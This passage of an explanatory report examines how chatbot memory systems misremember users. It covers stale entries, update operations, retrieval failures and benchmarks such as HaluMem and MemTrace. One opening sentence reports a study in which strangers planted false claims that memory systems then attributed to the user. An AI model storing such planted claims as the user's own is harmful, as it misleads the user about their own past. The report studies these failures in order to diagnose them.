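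Memory systems can also record other people's claims as the user's own. In *Is it my preference?* (2026), an assistant exchanged messages with strangers who were trying to mislead it, and three memory systems attributed 76% to 99% of the strangers' planted claims to the assistant's user.

### A simulation remembered as real

In the clearest report from an actual user, a chatbot treated a simulated investment as a real one. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes asking the chatbot to simulate some stock market investments and making it clear that this was just for fun. Almost six months later, while planning real investments, Grush asked a related question. The chatbot confidently cited a fake stock from the simulation as one Grush had invested in, and reported how much its value had risen.

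Grush doesn't name the chatbot or show the stored entry. The memory writer may have dropped the word "simulated", or the answering model may have ignored it. If the company was fictional too, the model must also have made up the gain. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it shows that explicitly labelling something as simulated doesn't always keep a chatbot from later treating it as real.

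In a second incident, Gemini brought up a fictional country from an older, unrelated project while Grush was brainstorming a story. This was a nuisance but not a misremembered fact, since nothing in Grush's account suggests that Gemini took the country for a real one.

### Whether silence counts as agreement

A defender of current memory systems could argue that users often accept a chatbot's suggestion by carrying on without saying yes, so a system that records unchallenged suggestions will usually be right.

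Real conversations give this objection some support. In the Grounding Layer study, language models found 395 proposals by assistants in WildChat, a collection of chats with ChatGPT, and classified what users did next. The count includes only proposals about how the assistant would proceed, not advice for the user.

| User's response | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted explicitly | 29 | 7.3% |
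| Accepted with limits | 8 | 2.0% |
| Built on the proposal without saying yes | 163 | 41.3% |
| Changed it | 85 | 21.5% |
| Rejected it | 14 | 3.5% |
| Did not respond to it | 96 | 24.3% |

Tacit acceptance was more than five times as common as explicit acceptance in these chats, so a memory system that waited for a clear yes would miss most of the agreement. But an assistant that asks for confirmation every time is tiresome. With DeepSeek, Hermes asked for unnecessary confirmation in 68% of cases and OpenJarvis in 89%.

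But building on a proposal is different from ignoring it. A memory writer that counted a proposal as accepted unless the user changed or rejected it would record 296 of these proposals as agreed, including 96 (32%) for which the user had given no sign either way.

How much silence reveals depends on who stays silent. If $A$ means that the user accepts the proposal and $S$ that they don't respond to it, then by Bayes' theorem

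$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(\neg A \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(S \mid \neg A)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}.$$

Silence is evidence of acceptance only if people who accept are more likely to stay silent than people who don't. That is true in a meeting where the chair asks for objections, because anyone who disagrees will probably speak up. It is much less likely to be true in a chat, where the user may have skimmed a long reply or may not know that the assistant will remember its own suggestion.

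A user who builds on an assistant's proposal may be agreeing to it only for the task at hand. In one test conversation, the assistant proposed registering the user for in-person sessions, and the user replied, "Email me the schedule and the address." The reply is good evidence that the user wants to attend these sessions in person, but not that they always prefer to.

The memory systems' behavior doesn't fit the objection well either. If they were recognizing tacit agreement, they should treat a user who builds on a proposal very differently from one who ignores it. In the experiment with 40 scenarios, these were the shares of stored proposals that each system recorded as general preferences:

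| Memory system | Accepted explicitly | Built on | Ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mem0 | 83% | 22% | 10% |
| MemOS | 57% | 5% | 2% |
| LangMem | 84% | 79% | 77% |

LangMem barely distinguished the three. Mem0 and MemOS distinguished them more carefully, but this didn't help the answering model. Averaged over these systems and the full conversations, DeepSeek acted without asking equally often (31% of cases) after the user had built on the proposal and after the user had ignored it.

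So the writer can reasonably record an unchallenged suggestion as accepted if the user then acted on it and the entry covers no more than what they did. If the user in March had answered the suggestion of evening classes with "Which ones start in September?", the writer could store that the user was looking into evening classes for September, but not that they prefer them. If the user only asked for a soup recipe, the writer can still store the suggestion, but only as the assistant's. Before a costly or hard-to-undo action, such as paying a course deposit, the assistant should ask even if the user seemed interested.

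## Memories that were true when written

A stale memory is an entry that was true when the writer stored it and has since become false. Checking the entry against the conversation it came from won't reveal the error, because the two still match. In the nursing-school example, the January entry about the garden center is still an accurate record of what the user wrote that month, even after the user quits.

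### How entries go out of date

The simplest cause is a change that nobody tells the chatbot about. The reprint in the Hindustan Times describes a hypothetical user who mentions training for a marathon, tears a knee ligament within the next six months, and keeps getting meal plans for someone very active. No update step can correct this entry, since no message mentions the injury. The chatbot can only give the entry less weight as it ages, or ask the user whether it is still true.

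Sometimes the user does report the change, but the old entry remains alongside the new one. According to an OpenAI FAQ quoted by Thurrott, ChatGPT's older saved memories could contradict one another, such as "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle." If the retriever selects only the first entry, the context window contains no information about the injury.

An entry can also become false because the writer stored a relative date without the day it counts from. OpenAI's example is "The user is planning their birthday party for next Saturday". If the writer stored this on Wednesday 3 June with no date attached, an answering model that reads it two weeks later will treat the party as upcoming, even though it has already taken place. The entry "On 3 June the user was planning a birthday party for Saturday 13 June" would stay true, but the writer would have to work out whether "next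 Saturday" meant the 6th or the 13th.

### Keep, add, replace or delete

When the user says something new, the update step must, for each related entry, either keep the old entry and drop the new information, add a new entry beside the old one, replace the old one, or delete both.

Suppose the user writes in June that they have left the garden center for a job at a bakery. The old entry is "The user works at a garden center", and the new one is "The user works at a bakery". In July the user asks what the chatbot knows about their work.

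| Choice | Entries in the store | Likely reply in July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | Garden center | You work at a garden center. |
| Add | Garden center, bakery | You have two jobs, at a garden center and a bakery. |
| Delete | Neither | You have never mentioned a job. |
| Replace | Bakery | You work at a bakery. |

Only the last reply is true. Deleting both entries leaves nothing false in the store, but it leads the chatbot to say "You have never mentioned a job", which is a false claim about past conversations. If the bakery were a second job at weekends, adding the new entry would be right, and replacing the old one would lead the chatbot to leave out the garden center.

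These choices go back to *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* (2022), by Bae and colleagues at the Korean company Naver. *Effortless Integration of Memory Management into Open-Domain Conversation Systems* (2023) calls their work the first attempt at the problem. Bae and colleagues named the operations PASS, APPEND, REPLACE and DELETE. After each session, a classifier assigned one of them to every pair of an old sentence and a new one. Software then removed the outdated old sentences before dropping any new sentences that a surviving old one already covered. In the reverse order, a new sentence could be dropped because of an old one that was itself about to be removed.

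DELETE was for matters that were over. If the old sentence was "having a cold and taking medicine" and the new one was "cold is all better now", the system removed both so that the chatbot wouldn't keep returning to the cold. As a result, the chatbot could no longer tell the user when they were last ill.

The best classifier chose the right operation for 84.1% of test pairs. Individual human annotators agreed with the majority label 87.5% of the time, so there was little room for improvement on that measure. A classifier trained only to recognize logical implication and contradiction scored 71.5%, partly because it had no equivalent of DELETE and partly because it missed updates that require common sense. For example, "planning to see a doctor" doesn't contradict "went to the hospital", but the second should usually replace the first.

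Bae and colleagues also had crowdworkers play users over five sessions, imagined as one to two weeks apart, and rate how well the chatbot remembered. On a scale where 0 is a worker's average rating and 1 is one standard deviation above it, the updating system scored 0.44, a system that only added entries scored 0.00, and one without memory scored −1.31. Updating therefore improved ratings about a third as much as having a memory at all. These ratings measure workers' impressions, not the number of false statements, and ratings for consistency did not differ measurably between the systems.

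The method was also slow. Each comparison took about 80 milliseconds, so comparing ten new sentences with 1,000 old ones, one pair at a time, would take over 13 minutes. Developers can now have a language model do the whole job with one prompt, but the wording has to be exact. *Generation-Based and Emotion-Reflected Memory Update* (2026) includes such a prompt with the same four labels. Its definitions of PASS and REPLACE both cover a new sentence that implies the old one. If the store contains "The user has a sister" and the new sentence is "The user has a sister with asthma", a model could follow the instructions, choose PASS and discard the detail about asthma.

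### Changes the user only implies

The four operations work best when the new information is plainly about the old entry, but people often mention a change without connecting it to what they said before. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios built around such changes. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions having broken a leg playing basketball, but never says that they have stopped cycling.

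Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario. The table shows how the strongest model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did with the conversations in its context window. The first column covers scenarios where both messages concern the same fact, as when a Seattle resident mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The second covers scenarios where the change follows indirectly, as with the broken leg.

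| Question | Same fact | Indirect change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the old fact still true? | 92% | 69% |
| A request that assumes the old fact, such as a bike maintenance plan | 30% | 14% |
| A neutral request, such as a commute plan for the week | 71% | 55% |

The model usually recognized the change when asked about it directly, but used the outdated fact when a request was based on it. A real user with a broken leg is unlikely to ask for a bike maintenance plan, so the second row probably exaggerates the practical problem. The third row is closer to ordinary use, and Gemini still failed 29% to 45% of those requests. Newer models may do better.

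Memory systems often fail to update an outdated entry even after finding it. LightMem, the best of five existing systems tested, compares new information with the three most similar old entries. Those three included the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem flagged only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update. Nearly all of them stayed in memory alongside the newer information.

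As a remedy, Chao and colleagues propose a prototype called CUPMem, which looks beyond the most similar entries to others that the change might affect. It marks each one as still valid, stale, replaced or unknown. The older scheme had no way to mark an entry as unknown. After the accident, there is good reason to doubt that the user still cycles to work but no information about how they get there now, so neither "cycles" nor "takes the bus" belongs in the store.

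With GPT-4o mini, the prototype scored 68.0% overall, compared with 8.7% for the same model without a memory system. When asked directly, it recognized in 89% to 91% of cases that the old fact no longer held. It correctly answered 75% to 78% of the requests that assumed the old fact, while most of the other systems scored close to zero on these. It correctly answered only 32% to 43% of neutral requests, so it was much better at rejecting an outdated assumption than at planning around the new situation.

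### ChatGPT's dreaming

OpenAI gives similar reasons for the failure of its old system in its account of the memory it rebuilt in June 2026. The old system relied on cues in the conversation to save a memory, and on users to update it. If a user asked ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore in July, nothing prompted it to revise the entry when the trip ended.

In one of OpenAI's illustrations, a user at home in California asks for takeout that is still open. ChatGPT replies that it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends places there that never close. It is Saturday afternoon in California, but ChatGPT is using an outdated location, so it also gets the day and hour wrong.

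Dreaming, the background process that now maintains ChatGPT's memory, revises entries as time passes. After the trip, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", adding the missing year.

OpenAI tested three generations of the system: saved memories alone (2024), saved memories with the first version of dreaming (2025), and the rebuilt version (2026). The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports these success rates:

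| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Staying current | not reported | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The Decoder also reports that the score for following the user's preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. The test of staying current uses prompts whose right answers change over time. Failures on it fell from 47.8% to 24.9% in a year.

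It isn't clear how many of the remaining failures are false statements, because a success rate also counts unhelpful replies as failures. OpenAI's illustrations include both kinds. The Singapore reply puts the user on the wrong continent. In another example, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and ChatGPT without memory gives general advice for any camera, which is unhelpful but contains nothing false about the user.

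The 24.9% could therefore be mostly generic replies or mostly confident references to trips that have ended. The improvement since 2025 is ambiguous for the same reason. A system that mentioned fewer old facts could make fewer false statements but omit more, and one that recalled more could do the reverse. Reporting correct, missing and false answers separately would resolve the ambiguity.

### Measuring reliance on outdated memories

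*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark that checks replies for outdated facts. It simulates ten people with different professions talking to an assistant over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly histories average 1,991 sessions and about 1,171 changes to what the assistant should remember, of which 18% are updates and 19% are deletions.

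Each of the 600 questions has a list of current facts that the reply should include and outdated ones that it should leave out. If $P$ is the share of the $N_p$ current facts that the reply includes, and $F$ the share of the $N_f$ outdated facts that it avoids, the score is

$$\mathrm{FAMA} = \max\left(0,\; P - \frac{N_f}{N_p + N_f}\,(1 - F)\right).$$

FAMA stands for Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy. If a question has three current facts and one outdated one, a reply that includes all four facts scores $1 - \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.75$, while a reply that leaves out one current fact but says nothing outdated scores 0.67. In general, with $N_p$ current facts and $N_f$ outdated ones, each outdated fact in a reply lowers the score by $1/(N_p + N_f)$ and each missing current fact lowers it by $1/N_p$, so an omission always lowers the score more than a stale statement does. A chatbot that says it has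 no record scores 0, the same as one that relies entirely on outdated facts. FAMA is still better than a score that ignores outdated facts, but a low result doesn't show whether a system is omitting current facts or repeating outdated ones.

The size of the penalty is more informative. It lowered the six memory systems' total scores, out of a maximum of 300 across the three kinds of task, by an average of 18.2 points on the weekly histories and 29.5 on the quarterly ones. Uddin and colleagues conclude that the systems relied more on obsolete information as their stores grew, but some of the rise may come from the test itself, since longer histories contain more outdated facts to repeat. The penalty also changed the ranking on the monthly histories, where Nemori scored below MemoryOS and A-Mem for including current facts but above both after the deduction.

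Uddin and colleagues then read 75 wrong answers, 25 for each task, from whichever memory system did best on that task. In 16 of the 25 bad recommendations, the system had failed to discard an outdated memory. For example, one user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system suggested a historical biography. In the other two tasks, incomplete retrieval explained 18 of the 25 failures to recall information and all 25 failures to reason from it.

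So outdated memories seem to cause the most harm when the chatbot gives advice. The sample is small, and 16 out of 25 is compatible with a true share from about 45% to 80%. This is a share of bad recommendations, not of all recommendations. The users were simulated and every system answered with GPT-4o mini, so the result is better evidence of what kind of error occurs than of how often it occurs in current products.

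### What a revision can break

Automatic revision removes stale entries, but each revision can also introduce an error. In OpenAI's description of the Singapore example, the end of the trip prompts the change from "You're going" to "You went". If the user canceled the trip in June and never mentioned it, the revision would turn an outdated plan into an event that didn't take place. The error would also be harder to catch, because ChatGPT would have no reason to ask whether a past trip is still on. A safer revision would be "You planned to be in Singapore in July 2026".

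Revising entries based on hints is even riskier. In one example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot during relentless dry heat. Chao and colleagues treat this as invalidating the belief that the user lives in Portland. The user may well have moved, but they could also be on a hiking trip, and a system that acts on such evidence will sometimes record a move when someone is only on vacation. Marking the home city as unknown would do less harm than replacing it.

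Repeated rewriting can also preserve an old mistake. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out science and household tasks in text-based simulations. At every step, a small language model rewrites the agent's memory from the previous version, the last action and the current observation, so an error in one version becomes part of the input for the next.

In one episode, the agent's memory recorded that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. The rewritten memory had the correct room but still included the substance in the pot. Over later rewrites, the false claim about the pot remained despite repeated observations that it was empty, then became vague and finally disappeared without being corrected. The location also became wrong again.

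Choi and colleagues picked this episode afterwards, so it shows that such errors can persist but not how often they do. Two of the four other training methods they tried improved the agents' task scores. Those scores can't show whether the memories became more accurate, because the training also affected how the agents chose their actions. A rewrite that discards most of the history would also remove errors, but it would remove correct facts that the agent still needs.

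A rough calculation shows why inherited errors matter. Suppose 1% of correct entries go stale each month. Without revision, about 21% are false after two years ($1 - 0.99^{24}$). Now suppose a nightly rewrite removes every stale entry but damages one correct entry in a thousand and never repairs the damage. After two years, it has damaged about 52% of the entries that stayed in the store throughout ($1 - 0.999^{730}$). The rates are invented, and a real system wouldn't rewrite every entry every night. But a small error rate per rewrite can outweigh a much larger rate of staleness if the errors accumulate. In Liu and Zhao's experiment, most entries had changed in time or certainty after only four rounds.

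The outcome depends heavily on whether the process goes back to the original conversations, which would let it correct earlier mistakes as well as remove outdated entries. OpenAI says dreaming consults the chat history, which gives ChatGPT a better chance than a system that sees only its previous summary. Having the evidence isn't always enough, though, since the agent in the simulation could observe the empty pot and still erred.

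### The divorce that kept coming up

Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, said in a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times that he had mentioned his wife and three children to a chatbot. After the couple separated, he had to tell the chatbot so that it wouldn't include his wife in plans for a future trip. Until then, its memory of his family was out of date because nobody had told it about the change.

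After he told the chatbot about the divorce, it kept bringing the subject up. When he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that he might be stretching himself thin because of the divorce, and when he complained about a bad day at work, it connected his stress to the divorce too. The stored fact was now correct, so updating it again would not have helped. The chatbot was overusing it. Its explanations were also unsupported, because knowing about a divorce doesn't establish that it caused a bad day at work. If the chatbot stored such an explanation, the added cause would make the entry a distortion.

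A memory that a chatbot brings up too often needs a different control from one that is out of date. ChatGPT now has a "Don't mention this again" option, which according to OpenAI reduces future references to the information without deleting its source. That would suit a divorced man who wants the chatbot to leave his ex-wife out of travel plans but not to bring up the divorce every time he has a bad day.

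Del Rosario's diet is harder to classify. He had told the chatbot he was trying to lose weight, and it brought this up when he wanted restaurant recommendations while out of town. The entry was true because he still had the goal, but he didn't intend to stick to it on that trip, so the chatbot was wrong to apply it to his request.

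## At which step the error enters

When a chatbot misstates a user's past, the fault may lie with the writer, the update step, the retriever or the answering model, and the reply seldom reveals which. Take the user who left the garden center for a bakery in June. In July they ask the chatbot to draft a letter to their employer, and it addresses the letter to the garden center. Four different faults could produce this letter:

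| Step | What went wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Writer | It stored nothing about the bakery. |
| Update | It took the bakery entry for a duplicate of the entry about the garden center and dropped it. |
| Retriever | The store contains both entries, but only the one about the garden center reached the context window. |
| Answering model | It had both entries, with their dates, and used the older one. |

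If the bakery entry doesn't exist, a better retriever can't find it. If the entry exists but never reaches the context window, improving the step that writes entries won't help.

Most tests of memory systems score only the final answers. If a test has $J$ questions $q_j$ with right answers $y_j^*$, the score in the notation used earlier is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_j = y_j^*\right], \qquad \hat{y}_j = A\big(R(U(E(D)), q_j),\, q_j\big).$$

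The bracket equals 1 if the reply is right and 0 if it is wrong, whichever of the four faults caused the error. A fault can also leave the score unchanged. For example, if the store contains a false entry that the user has applied to nursing school, the reply will still be right when the question is only which career they had mentioned.

### How HaluMem checks each step

Chen and colleagues built HaluMem to inspect a memory store right after each session, before anyone asks a question. This requires a list of what the store should contain, so they generated the users' lives first and the conversations afterwards:

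1. They drew short character descriptions from a public collection, turned them into structured profiles by fixed rules, and had GPT-4o check and refine the results. Each profile has a stable background, changing circumstances such as health and career, and six to eight preferences.
2. They planned each person's future around a few career events. Jobs, health and relationships change along with these events, while preferences change at random.
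3. They turned the plan into a dated series of events. An event that changes a preference records the old state, the new one and the cause.
4. For each event, they produced a summary of a conversation and a list of the facts that a memory system should store from it.
5. They expanded the summaries into full dialogues and planted false statements in the assistant's turns.
6. They wrote questions, each linked to the facts that support its answer.

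The planted statements resemble real facts about the user. The assistant mentions them in the conversation and the user doesn't comment on them, as with the suggestion of evening classes in the nursing-school example. A good memory writer should not save them.

The medium data set has 20 users with about 69 sessions each, 14,948 listed facts and 3,467 questions. The long set has the same facts and questions, but Chen and colleagues padded it with unrelated exchanges about general knowledge and mathematics, which increased the average history from about 160,000 tokens to a million. Eight people checked 700 of the medium set's sessions and judged that 95.7% of the facts and questions they saw were correct.

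HaluMem then scores a memory system on what it extracts, what it updates and what the answering model says. For extraction, the two measures closest to misremembering are

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j, \qquad \text{False memory resistance} = \frac{N_{\text{ignored}}}{N_{\text{planted}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of entries the system wrote, $s_j$ is the score of entry $j$ between 0 and 1, and $N_{\text{ignored}}$ is the number of planted statements that it did not store. Recall, a third measure, is the share of the listed facts that the system extracted correctly.

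For updates and answers, each error rate is a share of all cases:

$$\text{Wrong updates} = \frac{N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{due}}}, \quad \text{Missed updates} = \frac{N_{\text{missed}}}{N_{\text{due}}}, \quad \text{False answers} = \frac{N_{\text{false}}}{N_{\text{questions}}}, \quad \text{Missing answers} = \frac{N_{\text{missing}}}{N_{\text{questions}}}.$$

$N_{\text{due}}$ counts the updates the system should have made. An answer is false if it contains wrong or fabricated information, and missing if the system leaves the question unanswered because it lacks the memory.

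### What HaluMem found

Chen and colleagues tested six systems, all with GPT-4o as the answering model. The table leaves out Zep, whose entries they couldn't read session by session, and a version of Mem0 with an added graph, which scored about the same as the standard version.

| System | Recall | Extraction accuracy | Planted statements ignored | Correct answers | False answers | Missing answers |
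| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mem0, medium | 42.91% | 60.86% | 56.80% | 53.02% | 19.17% | 27.81% |
| Memobase, medium | 14.55% | 32.29% | 80.78% | 35.33% | 29.97% | 34.71% |
| MemOS, medium | 74.07% | 59.55% | 44.94% | 67.23% | 15.17% | 17.59% |
| Supermemory, medium | 41.53% | 60.83% | 51.77% | 54.07% | 22.24% | 23.69% |
| Mem0, long | 3.23% | 46.01% | 87.65% | 28.11% | 17.29% | 54.60% |
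| Memobase, long | 6.18% | 25.61% | 85.39% | 33.60% | 29.46% | 36.96% |
| MemOS, long | 81.90% | 43.77% | 28.85% | 64.44% | 16.61% | 18.95% |
| Supermemory, long | 53.02% | 29.71% | 36.86% | 53.77% | 22.21% | 24.02% |

In the top row, Mem0 wrote 16,291 entries from the medium set, with an average score of 60.86%. It ignored 56.80% of the 2,648 planted statements and stored the other 1,140 or so. Using Mem0's entries, GPT-4o answered about 1,838 questions correctly and 665 incorrectly, and left 964 unanswered.

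The accuracy figure does not mean that 39% of Mem0's entries were false. Chen and colleagues also scored the 10,556 entries that matched a listed fact separately, and these averaged 86.26%. The other 5,735 entries must then have averaged only about 14%:

$$\frac{0.6086 \times 16{,}291 - 0.8626 \times 10{,}556}{5{,}735} \approx 0.14.$$

Some of those entries were surely inventions, but others may have been true notes too trivial for the list, since the test is also meant to discourage irrelevant entries. Supermemory's results on the long set support this reading. It wrote 22,551 entries from the medium set and 77,134 from the long one, and its accuracy halved, although the added conversations contained almost nothing personal to get wrong. Many of the extra entries were probably notes about mathematics questions. Liu and Zhao, using dialogues from the same medium set, checked only whether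 the conversations supported each entry, and found that about one in five entries were unsupported.

MemOS had by far the best recall but was the worst at ignoring planted statements. On the long set, it found 81.90% of the listed facts and ignored only 28.85% of the planted statements. A system that stores nearly everything will also store the assistant's mistakes. Surprisingly, this had little effect on the answers. Between the medium and long sets, the number of planted statements that MemOS stored rose from about 1,460 to 1,880, while false answers rose only from 15.17% to 16.61%. Either most of the planted statements had little to do with the questions, or better entries outranked them.

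Memobase found only 14.55% of the listed facts on the medium set and ignored 80.78% of the planted statements, yet 29.97% of the answers were false, the highest rate of any system. This suggests that the answering model sometimes fills gaps in the memory store with invented facts instead of answering "I don't know".

But Memobase's gaps may not have come from its writer alone. Its interface limits retrieved text by length rather than by number of entries, and Chen and colleagues set that limit at 500 tokens per question, while the other systems could return 20 entries. Its extraction accuracy was also low, so some of its false answers may have repeated false entries. Mem0 had much larger gaps on the long set, with a recall of 3.23%, but only 17.29% of its answers were false. Missing entries can therefore lead to invented answers, but they don't always.

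The rate of wrong updates was no higher than 1.15% for any system, but Chen and colleagues warn that this is not reassuring, because most updates that were due never happened. Of the updates the systems did make on the medium set, the share that were wrong ranged from 0.7% for MemOS to 6.6% for Supermemory and 9.6% for Memobase.

Six of HaluMem's nine authors work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS, the system with the best recall and the most correct answers. The team published its data and code, so others can check the result, but it also decided what a store should contain, and a different list might have suited a different product. GPT-4o wrote the answers and judged them. A model may rate its own phrasing too highly, but this would affect all six systems, so it matters more for the rates than for the ranking.

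### The nearest entry and the right one

Most retrievers rank entries by how similar they are to the user's message. With $e(q)$ as the embedding of the message and $e(m)$ as that of an entry, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q, m) = \frac{e(q) \cdot e(m)}{\lVert e(q) \rVert\, \lVert e(m) \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. The retriever computes it for every entry and selects the entries with the highest scores, often the top six, ten or twenty.

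Two texts can be close in this sense because they mention the same person and the same sort of thing, even if one doesn't answer the other. Say the store contains these entries:

- On 9 April the user's sister went to the hospital for a routine check-up.
- On 2 May the user's sister had an asthma attack, and doctors kept her in overnight.

In June the user asks, "When was my sister in the hospital with her asthma?" The April entry contains the word "hospital" and is about the right sister, so a weak embedding model could well rank it above the correct entry. If only one entry fits in the context window, the chatbot may answer "on 9 April", which is the date of a different event involving the same sister, even though every entry in the store is true.

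High similarity is therefore poor evidence of relevance. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports an experiment with agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. In a store that never deleted anything, the share of useful entries among the top five retrieved fell from 20.2% to 12.4% when artificial distractors made up 75% of what went into memory. Its retrieved entries still had the highest average similarity in the comparison, at 0.87, because the distractors resembled the tasks. Chatbots have the same ranking problem, though the experiment did not test them.

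### Tracing a wrong answer back to its step

*MemTrace*, from May 2026, starts from a wrong answer and works out where the needed information was lost. It adds logging to four memory systems to record each operation's inputs and outputs. The linked records form a graph that can be used to follow a fact from the user's message through the store to the reply. The graphs have about 2,260 nodes on average.

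An operation counts as the source of the failure if it meets three conditions:

- Its own output was wrong.
- Everything that fed into it was right.
- Correcting its output would have led to the right answer, assuming that all later steps worked perfectly.

For example, if the writer never stored the bakery, the writer is to blame, whatever the retriever did afterwards.

The researchers collected 1,514 wrong answers on three sets of conversations, LoCoMo, LongMemEval and RealMem. They then labeled cases by hand until they had 40 genuine failures for each system. All four systems used GPT-4.1 mini for any writing and for answering, and retrieved at most ten entries or passages.

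| System | Where its failures came from |
| --- | --- |
| Recent history kept directly in a 32,000-token window | No retrieval errors, since there is no retriever. The system lost information as it updated the window, or the model misused what was there. |
| Search over verbatim passages | No extraction errors, since there is no writer. Retrieval failed often. |
| Mem0 | The widest mix, with errors in extraction, updating, retrieval and the final answer. |
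| EverMemOS | Very few extraction errors. Retrieval failed often, partly because a second ranking step pushed the needed entries out of the top ten. |

Deletion caused none of the failures, but only Mem0 could delete entries, and it rarely did. Every system sometimes answered wrongly even with the right entries in the context window.

The labels involve considerable judgment. Three people labeled each case, and the rate at which any two of them disagreed ranged from 3% to 46%. Of the 230 apparent failures they reviewed, 160 were genuine, 67 were mistakes in the test, and three were errors by the automatic grader, so about 30% were not the fault of any memory system. In one of the test mistakes, the answer key gives six as the number of games a character mentioned winning, but the listed evidence supports only five.

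*MemTrace* also automates the tracing. A language model starts with the messages most likely to contain the needed fact and follows that fact forward through the graph. With GPT-5.4, this method identified the right kind of error in 54% of all cases and in 70% of those from Mem0. GPT-5.4 also wrote a report on Mem0's failures from the automatic results, so the individual cases in that report are less certain than the hand-labeled ones.

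In the report's clearest update error, someone said they had made a piece of artwork "last week". The entry originally gave the correct date, in August. A later update kept the wording but changed the date to October, which made the artwork appear two months newer than it was. In a similar case, a character named Dave mentioned a car show he had been to "last weekend" and later a different one "last Friday". The update step replaced one visit with the other, so the store contained only one car show.

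An error like this is hard to see in the stored memory alone. The entry "The user made a painting last week", dated October, looks normal, and finding the error requires the original message or a log of the change.

Other errors in the report occurred during retrieval. Mem0 had stored that Calvin had recently got a Ferrari, but the retriever selected vaguer entries about Calvin and vehicles, so the answering model could say only that he had got some vehicle. Another user had raised their count of bird species from 27 to 32. Both totals were in the store, but only the older one reached the context window. The reply therefore gave the old count as current, and someone who saw only that reply would probably blame the update step.

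### Required memories that never surface

In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) measured retrieval separately from writing. They stored each turn of LongMemEval conversations verbatim, so nothing could be lost or altered at the writing step. Each of their 30 questions needs several pieces of evidence (113 in total), and the stores average 487 turns. The retriever could place six turns in the context window.

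The search never selected 61 of the 113 required memories (54%), even when Behnam and Wang repeated it many times and randomly removed other memories from the store to make room. It almost never selected another six. On LoCoMo, it never selected 67% of the required memories.

Partial retrieval hardly helped. The share of correct answers stayed near 20% until every required memory was in the context window, and then rose to 73%. Many of these questions ask for a total or a complete list, so a model given three of four purchases can easily answer "You bought three," and the retrieval omission becomes a misremembered fact. The other 27% of answers were wrong even with all the evidence in the context window, so most of those errors arose in the answering model.

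The 54% figure comes from a hard case, in which the questions needed several memories at once, there were only six slots, and the embedding model was small. When Behnam and Wang replayed conversations through Mem0, which returned 20 entries at a time, it missed 28.4% of the required memories. This figure is less exact because Behnam and Wang had to match Mem0's rewritten versions of what users said to the original turns.

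Returning a few more entries would not have solved Mem0's problem. The entries it missed had a median rank of 139 in stores that average 291 entries, roughly where a random order would have put them. To recover 90% of them, the retriever would have had to return 286 entries, nearly the whole store.

The same replay shows how quickly a product's weak points can change. In Behnam and Wang's version of Mem0, all 11,651 logged operations added an entry, and none updated or deleted one. That version therefore couldn't have changed the artwork's date, but it would have kept entries for both the garden center and the bakery.

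Behnam and Wang also give a formula for how much a memory matters to a reply. For a memory $m$ and a question $q$,

$$U(m \mid q) = P(m \in R \mid q) \times U_R(m \mid q),$$

where $P(m \in R \mid q)$ is the probability that the retriever selects the memory and $U_R(m \mid q)$ is its effect on the quality of the answer once it is in the context window. They use the formula to explain why a useful memory that never surfaces looks worthless. It applies equally to false memories, for which $U_R$ is negative. A false entry does no harm until the retriever selects it, so counting false entries in a store doesn't tell us how many false replies they cause.

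### Whether writing is the main source

Chen and colleagues conclude that errors arise and build up during extraction and updating, then spread to the answers. The argument that writing to memory is the main source of error has three premises, which are not equally strong.

The first argument for blaming the writing step is that later steps can't repair what is lost or distorted there, such as a dropped "may". This is true of systems that keep only the written entries, but not of those that can look up the original messages. But it shows only that writing errors are serious, not that most errors begin at that step.

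Writers also fail often. Of the systems whose entries Chen and colleagues could read, all but MemOS missed at least 46% of the listed facts. Their accuracy figures probably overstate the number of false entries, but even one unsupported entry in five is a lot. Writers don't have to fail this often, since EverMemOS made very few extraction errors in *MemTrace*.

The third premise is that systems that are better at writing memories give better answers. On the medium set, MemOS had the highest recall and the most correct answers, and Memobase ranked last on both. But the systems also use different retrievers and answering prompts, so memory writing may not explain the gap in correct answers.

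Comparing Mem0 with itself avoids much of this problem. Its recall fell from 42.91% on the medium set to 3.23% on the long one, and correct answers fell from 53.02% to 28.11%. Bad extraction therefore seems to have cost it many right answers. But false answers fell slightly too, while missing answers nearly doubled. When the writer stored almost nothing, the chatbot mostly failed to answer instead of misremembering. (It could still get some questions right, because 828 of the 3,467 ask about things the user never mentioned, so the right reply is that there is no record.)

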